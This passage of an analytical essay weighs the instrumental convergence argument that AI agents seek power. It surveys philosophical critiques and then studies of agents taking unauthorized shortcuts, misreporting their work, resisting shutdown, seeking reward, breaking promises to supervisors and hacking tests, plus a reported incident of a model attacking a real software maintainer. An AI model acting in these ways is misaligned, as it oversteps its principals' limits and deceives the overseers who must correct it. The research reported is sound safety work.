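*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), a partial reply to Thorstad's earlier work and to other critics, describes how a defender of the instrumental convergence argument could respond. If most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power, developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they deploy a new agent, that they have trained the tendency out. This supports caution but falls well short of showing that such an agent is likely to seek power.

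Thorstad also disputes the argument that developers will probably deploy misaligned agents and that these will disempower people. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely but argues that an agent that cares slightly too much about green tea is no threat. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that the amount it could achieve would outweigh that disempowerment. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping".

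Under the earlier formula, if the agent always gives the same weight, *w*, to not breaking a rule, enough tasks will swamp that scruple. Even a *w* of 1,000 is too small once the agent cares about more than 20,020 tasks, which a large firm could easily supply. A scruple protects people better if its weight grows with the harm done, or if the agent won't break the rule for any number of tasks.

Thorstad thinks language models already show some of this moral understanding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumors because that is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. This answer is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how agents behave while doing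 a task, because a model gives nothing up by stating a moral principle in conversation, while an agent halfway through a difficult job may have to fail at it to act on the same principle.

Thorstad adds that the known cases of goals that generalize badly are far less serious than this argument requires. For example, one simple agent learned to collect keys instead of opening the chests they unlocked. That agent was trained only on a narrow game, while language models are trained on text about nearly every area of human life. This broader training makes an absurd goal like collecting keys less likely in a commercial system. It does less to prevent an agent from taking too many resources for an ordinary goal, because an agent could do that while understanding its instructions perfectly.

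### When taking power would be easy

Carlsmith explains why a scruple like Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank might not restrain a far more powerful agent. If an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could look for a way that didn't conflict with its scruples. For example, an agent that would never threaten anyone might still accept more and more authority from people glad to give it. Even a weak form of instrumental convergence would then be enough to lead the agent to seek power, because it would only need to see some advantage in having control.

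This reply depends on the extreme assumption that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI improved very fast, but not obvious. Other AIs would exist by then, including slightly weaker ones that could help guard against that agent. Carlsmith is less hopeful about avoiding a broader danger, in which people stay in control only because their restrictions work or because their AIs choose not to seek power. If several AIs guard one another, they might cooperate against people, or each might separately stop taking orders.

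An agent with an easy opportunity to gain power also may not want to use it. Thorstad observes that most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. An AI might likewise want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

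### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), uses decision theory to examine the thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would then be more likely to make. He finds only three biases: toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward choices that give her more choices later.

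The last bias can be strong in simple cases. If Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize has only a 1 in 10 chance of being her favorite, so she will wait 90 percent of the time. But the same bias can also make her more likely to risk death. Suppose she can play it safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. The bias makes her more likely to play roulette, because only roulette can lead to another choice. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology, and concludes that the three biases he does find give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

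Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing, and adds that the pursuit itself has drawbacks. If Sia's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring an empire first would only delay the delivery. *N* is 1 in terms of the earlier example.

One reader objected that Gallow's main result compares whole plans, while instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Even if a given plan that starts with better technology is no likelier to be best than one that doesn't, most of the best plans might still start that way, because better technology makes many more plans possible. Gallow answered that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and that he did not know which bias would be stronger. Other readers doubted his model's assumption that an agent's desires about similar outcomes are unrelated.

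Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals.

Tarsney's result is more favorable to the thesis but has a similar limit. He shows that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, although we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. Control of a port is more useful than control of a newspaper for some goals and less useful for others. This ambiguity shrinks as an agent's power becomes closer to absolute, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it most wants. The thesis is therefore most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power. Tarsney is skeptical of the coherence argument, but he still reaches the first premise because he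 expects people to build increasingly agentic systems for their economic value.

### How much follows from building agents

Choosing an agent's desires at random, as Gallow does, is a fair test of the claim that agents will seek power whatever they want. It is less relevant to profitable agents, because firms choose their tasks. Most long jobs go better with more computing power, money or access, and the work stops if the agent stops. So the weakest form of instrumental convergence, the claim that resources and staying in operation would help an agent reach its goals, holds for nearly all of these jobs. Firms also want agents to pursue these things within limits, for instance by reserving a server that the budget covers.

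Clark argues that human control can also hinder an agent. If the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, any chance that people will override it lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. This gives it an incentive to avoid human control, even if its goal is to make people happy. It could deceive the few people able to switch it off while benefiting millions of others, and lose very little by its own measure. Clark concedes that the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it isn't a prediction of what the agent will do. The agent might respond by complying or by making itself indispensable. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that is uncertain what its principals want and values their corrections, which is close to the assistant that Shah hoped for.

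A stronger form of the thesis, that agents will sometimes take more power than their principals allow, follows only if we also assume that an agent cares about enough tasks, has weak enough scruples and expects to get away with it. Firms will increase the number of tasks because longer jobs are worth more. They will want agents to have strong scruples where misconduct would hurt the firm, but will want this less reliably where it would hurt others. With many agents working for different owners, it is reasonable to expect some to meet all these conditions, though the argument doesn't establish how many.

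An AI agent built for profit won't necessarily try to disempower humanity. An ordinary job offers limited gains, and such an attempt would put all of them at risk. To have reason to try, the agent would need a goal with almost no upper limit, or one that extended far beyond its job. It would also need very little regard for human control and a good chance of defeating both people and other AIs. Customers don't ask for such goals or for disregard of human control, though faulty training might produce both. Commerce could do more to improve the agent's chance of success, because as firms let agents manage more money, computers and staff, an agent that wanted power would have to take less of it by force.

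## What tests of present agents show

Researchers can test whether present agents take more than their principals allow, and under what circumstances, but they cannot yet test an agent that has a good chance of defeating both people and other AIs. Suppose an agent that manages a team's cloud services moves another team's money into its own team's budget without permission. The job may have required the money, or training may have made such transfers a habit. The agent may have predicted that its grader would reward a finished job, or it may have been seeking more resources for whatever it does next. Only the last of these causes is general power-seeking, but the accounts would show the same transfer in every case. To find the cause, experimenters have to change one circumstance at a time and see whether the agent still moves the money.

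### Shortcuts in office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents on seven jobs that a company might give a remote assistant. Each job had files, policies, software tools and an approved way to do the work, as well as a shortcut that the instructions never pointed out. In one job, a team's cloud budget is about to run out, which would slow its service to customers. The agent can cut back some services and request an extension, or it can transfer credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut is to override a maintenance block to finish a software release, switch off the controls that are about to end an expensive training run, or leave hidden notes for the agent's future sessions.

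The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each job, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the state of the files and services to decide whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the score did not depend on the agent's explanation. After two manual corrections, the results showed that agents had taken the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent.

Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made up 66.3 percent of these cases. They took the shortcut in about 17 percent of their runs, compared with 2.2 percent for the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, so a different choice of jobs or models could have produced a very different overall rate.

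The paper reports most of its results as differences between versions, which imply these counts:

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
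| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1 percent combines different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules permitted the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade it and the approved route was open, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or about 2 percent. Blocking the approved route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. With that route blocked, an agent that obeyed the rules usually had to leave the job unfinished.

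Telling agents that success was critical made no difference to how often they broke rules. An agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks would break more rules when success matters more, but only if breaking them helped it succeed. In those versions the approved route was open, and agents completed 98.9 percent of jobs whenever it was open, so the shortcut could add almost nothing, however high the stakes. A better test would raise the stakes while the approved route is blocked, which none of the eight versions did.

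The run records suggest that most agents took the shortcut to finish the job. Three AI models reviewed the 86 cases and supported 83 of them, though no human has validated these classifications. In 74 of the 83, the agent tried the approved route first. In 69, it opened a policy or other document describing the limits before crossing them. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake would have had no reason to wait until the approved route failed.

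In one blocked version of the budget job, the model GLM-5.1 cut back services, was still 500 credits short, and took the rest from the other team. It noted that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described one unauthorized transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such statements don't prove deliberate deception.

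Simple measures reduced the problem in a small follow-up with the two Gemini models. On the three jobs that had produced the most cases, with the approved route blocked, these models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The rate fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded them to report obstacles instead of breaking policy. Stating the specific rule in the prompt had the same effect, as did giving the agent an official form to record that it was stuck. This supports the optimists' view that firms can correct faults they know about. But in one run with the form, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled it in only after overriding the maintenance block and releasing the software.

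### Useful and useless shortcuts

A separate comparison tests whether agents take a shortcut because it helps. Two versions of each job permitted the shortcut, but it helped complete the job in only one of them. If agents took it just because it was available, they should have taken it about equally often in both. They took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it was useless, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

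This is good evidence that usefulness affects what agents do, as one would expect of a goal-directed system. It is weaker evidence about disobedience, because the agents had permission in both versions. The comparison also can't rule out habit. An agent that had often earned reward by finding extra funds when it was short of money might have learned to do so only then. It would then look for funds when they were useful, even if it never reasoned about how to reach a goal.

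The comparison doesn't test instrumental convergence itself, which is a claim about many different goals. Each agent had one specific job, so the benchmark can't show what the agent would do with a different goal or none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept this limit and report no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

The runs were also short. Each was a single job with no later work to prepare for, so *N*, in terms of the earlier example, was probably close to 1. Even an agent with no scruples would have had little reason to stockpile anything. The benchmark came closest to testing preparation for later work in the job where an agent could leave hidden notes for its future sessions, but that job and three others together produced only 13 cases. The low overall rate is therefore weak evidence about agents that will manage a budget or a computer network for months.

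Agents might also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. The researchers found clear remarks about being tested in only 11 of the 1,680 records, and the agent did not take the shortcut in ten of those 11. But agents may have suspected a test without saying so.

### Resisting shutdown

Unclear instructions can produce behavior that looks like self-preservation. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2025 that models working on simple mathematics problems often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then examined whether the cause was self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, this follow-up indicates that ambiguity and sensitivity to prompt wording can explain much of the sabotage.

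Suppose experimenters tell an agent to solve ten problems and add that the computer will shut down after the seventh. If they don't say which instruction matters more, the agent may disable the shutdown because it interprets solving all ten problems as the priority. If they clearly state that the shutdown takes priority and the agent still disables it, the agent is disobeying, and they need an explanation other than ambiguous instructions.

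The title Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish later gave their paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, attributes the behavior to unfinished work. This explanation is compatible with the old argument for catastrophe, because Omohundro's chess robot also resists being unplugged only so that it can keep playing chess. An agent that understands that its principals want it to stop, but resists in order to finish, is behaving as instrumental convergence predicts. If it has misunderstood them, clearer instructions should solve the problem.

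Other experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the setting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, which looked for self-preservation, resource acquisition and protection of goals in realistic scenarios. It found low rates of these behaviors, but short additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act more like an agent had a large effect. This matters for commercial agents because companies also write prompts that encourage their agents to take initiative. In a separate benchmark, models under operational pressure in simulated scenarios often chose high-risk tools. The two studies used different definitions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

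### Changes during training

Tests of finished models can't show which stage of training produced their behavior. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, investigated this with OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 written tasks, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned and other deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it expressed such behavior, and the researchers counted the answers that scored at least 0.5.

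After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, 25.0 percent of answers reached that score. The rate rose to 38.2 percent after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. The rate reached 46.1 percent near step 200, then fell to 22.4 percent at step 800 and 11.8 percent at the end.

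Well over half of the rise from 25.0 to 46.1 percent therefore came before reinforcement learning began. Chance may explain part of the rest. The peak was 35 of the 76 tasks, while the versions tested just before and after it had 26 and 29. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only about 55 percent of the answers at the peak, compared with 88 percent at the end of training.

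The evidence for the later decline is stronger. The rate was below 25.0 percent in each of the last four versions, and in a larger OLMo-3 model it fell from 35.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 percent at the end of training. The smaller model's average score also fell, from 0.303 to 0.224. Alparslan and colleagues checked whether harmful wording in some tasks could explain the decline and concluded that it could not. They still advise caution about the exact rates because the judges often disagreed and the study covers only one model family and one benchmark.

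The researchers also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have affected the result. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, more of their answers may have been cut off before proposing anything for the judge to count.

If the decline is real, it counts against the claim that any reinforcement learning makes a model express more power-seeking. It doesn't test Harris's stronger prediction about long tasks. Extra money or computers don't help a model solve a mathematics problem, so training on such problems should not reward acquiring them. The test also scored what the model wrote, unlike the office benchmark, which recorded what agents did, so it is better evidence of how a model reasons and writes than of how an agent would behave at work.

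### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to pursue a high score. A model that does what its grader rewards will behave the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Turner had argued that a model need not know about or want its reward, but some models might still come to pursue it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, while the other's describe the opposite. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style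 it associates with the grader, its beliefs about the grader are affecting its behavior.

The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might suspect a test. They also found that they had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a model that learned only one party's preference sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it.

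Their measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies. If the first copy uses a style at rate *R*₁ when the grader favors it, and the second uses it at rate *R*₂ when the grader opposes it, the gap is

Δ = log(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that did not include safety training. They set the grader against three rival authorities in turn, which were users, OpenAI's leadership and a set of fictional European laws. The gap for each rival, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early versions to the late ones. When the researchers set the rivals against one another instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

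The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its job. A late version broke its promise in 87 percent of runs when the documents taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and in 9 percent when they taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. By the formula above, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

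The late version had broken its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any of the documents. The biggest change was therefore the sharp fall in broken promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to finish its task, gave a similar result.

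Models that had learned to cheat also sided with the grader more strongly. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by altering them. On a set of short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's choice of one coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's choice by 86. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

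Højmark and colleagues note that the evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. They also had to adjust the method extensively before it gave reliable results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt, made during a training course, to repeat the experiment on OLMo 3, in which the effect did not appear. The difference could come from the models, their training or the test itself, so the rise in o3 may not be typical.

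Seeking reward is different from seeking power in general. A model that seeks a good score may have no use for a larger budget once it has received that score. But reward-seeking can still lead to power-seeking, because a model can sometimes raise its score by gaining access to the grader, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face may have been trying to do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which were faulty or rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on graded work but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But it would do such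 things when the prompt said that it would be graded and the researchers made a grader clearly visible.

Hacker Opus seems to have acted dangerously to get a good grade, which is some evidence against a general desire for freedom or resources. This is less reassuring for commercial agents, because ordinary work is full of targets, automatic tests and performance scores. An agent trained like Hacker Opus might treat much of its job as graded.

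Other experiments have had different results on how far learning to cheat leads to other misbehavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models can learn to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. It contrasts this result with Anthropic's 2025 study, in which cheating led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The Anthropic researchers had also trained their model on synthetic documents. They could prevent the wider misalignment by stopping the cheating, adding varied safety training, or using training prompts that made cheating seem less like a violation.

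### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Researchers have started to study mathematically why a trait such as reward-seeking would spread during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its standard form, it divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

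When the Price equation is applied to reinforcement learning, *z* can stand for how strongly an attempt at a task shows a trait, and *w* for how much weight training gives that attempt. The first term, the covariance of *w* and *z*, is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward. The second term covers changes in the trait within those attempts. Researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and found that the equation accurately described changes in features inside the model. Because the covariance can be positive even if the trait did not cause the success, a useless or harmful trait can spread if it happens to accompany useful ones.

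In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a related way to measure the pressures that make traits more common. They hope that identifying the pressures that spread misaligned traits will let developers address those pressures directly.

Variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If there are ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be strengthened about 1,000 times. If every task is of a different kind, such a habit can be strengthened only once. But working out what the grader will reward can help with all 10,000 tasks in either case, so it gains an advantage over specialized habits as the tasks become more varied.

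*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold fall in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor.

This reasoning matters for the economic argument because firms want agents that can do many kinds of work, which gives developers a reason to vary the training. But trying to do what the user wants also works in many settings. If graders always reward what the user wants, training doesn't favor reward-seeking over that strategy. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, and such mistakes are more likely on long tasks whose results are hard to check. The o3 experiment fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because it compared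 different amounts of training rather than different degrees of variety.

### An attack during a test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows what an agent can do outside a simulation. The institute was running a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and the institute says no harm resulted.

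The model may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. The institute replayed the scenario and reported the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This makes that explanation less likely, although the model may not have believed what it was told. When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful.

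Thorstad treated GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumors as evidence of moral understanding. The replays show that a model can have such understanding and still not act on it during a task. The attack served the model's task, so it is best seen as an extreme task-driven shortcut, though a desire for a good score could have produced the same behavior. The attack doesn't show that the model wanted access or influence for any purpose beyond the test.

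Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Developers may have made them less prone to attack in general, or the models may behave better only when they suspect a test. The case for a real improvement would be stronger if the newer models also attacked less often than older ones in runs where neither expressed suspicion, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.
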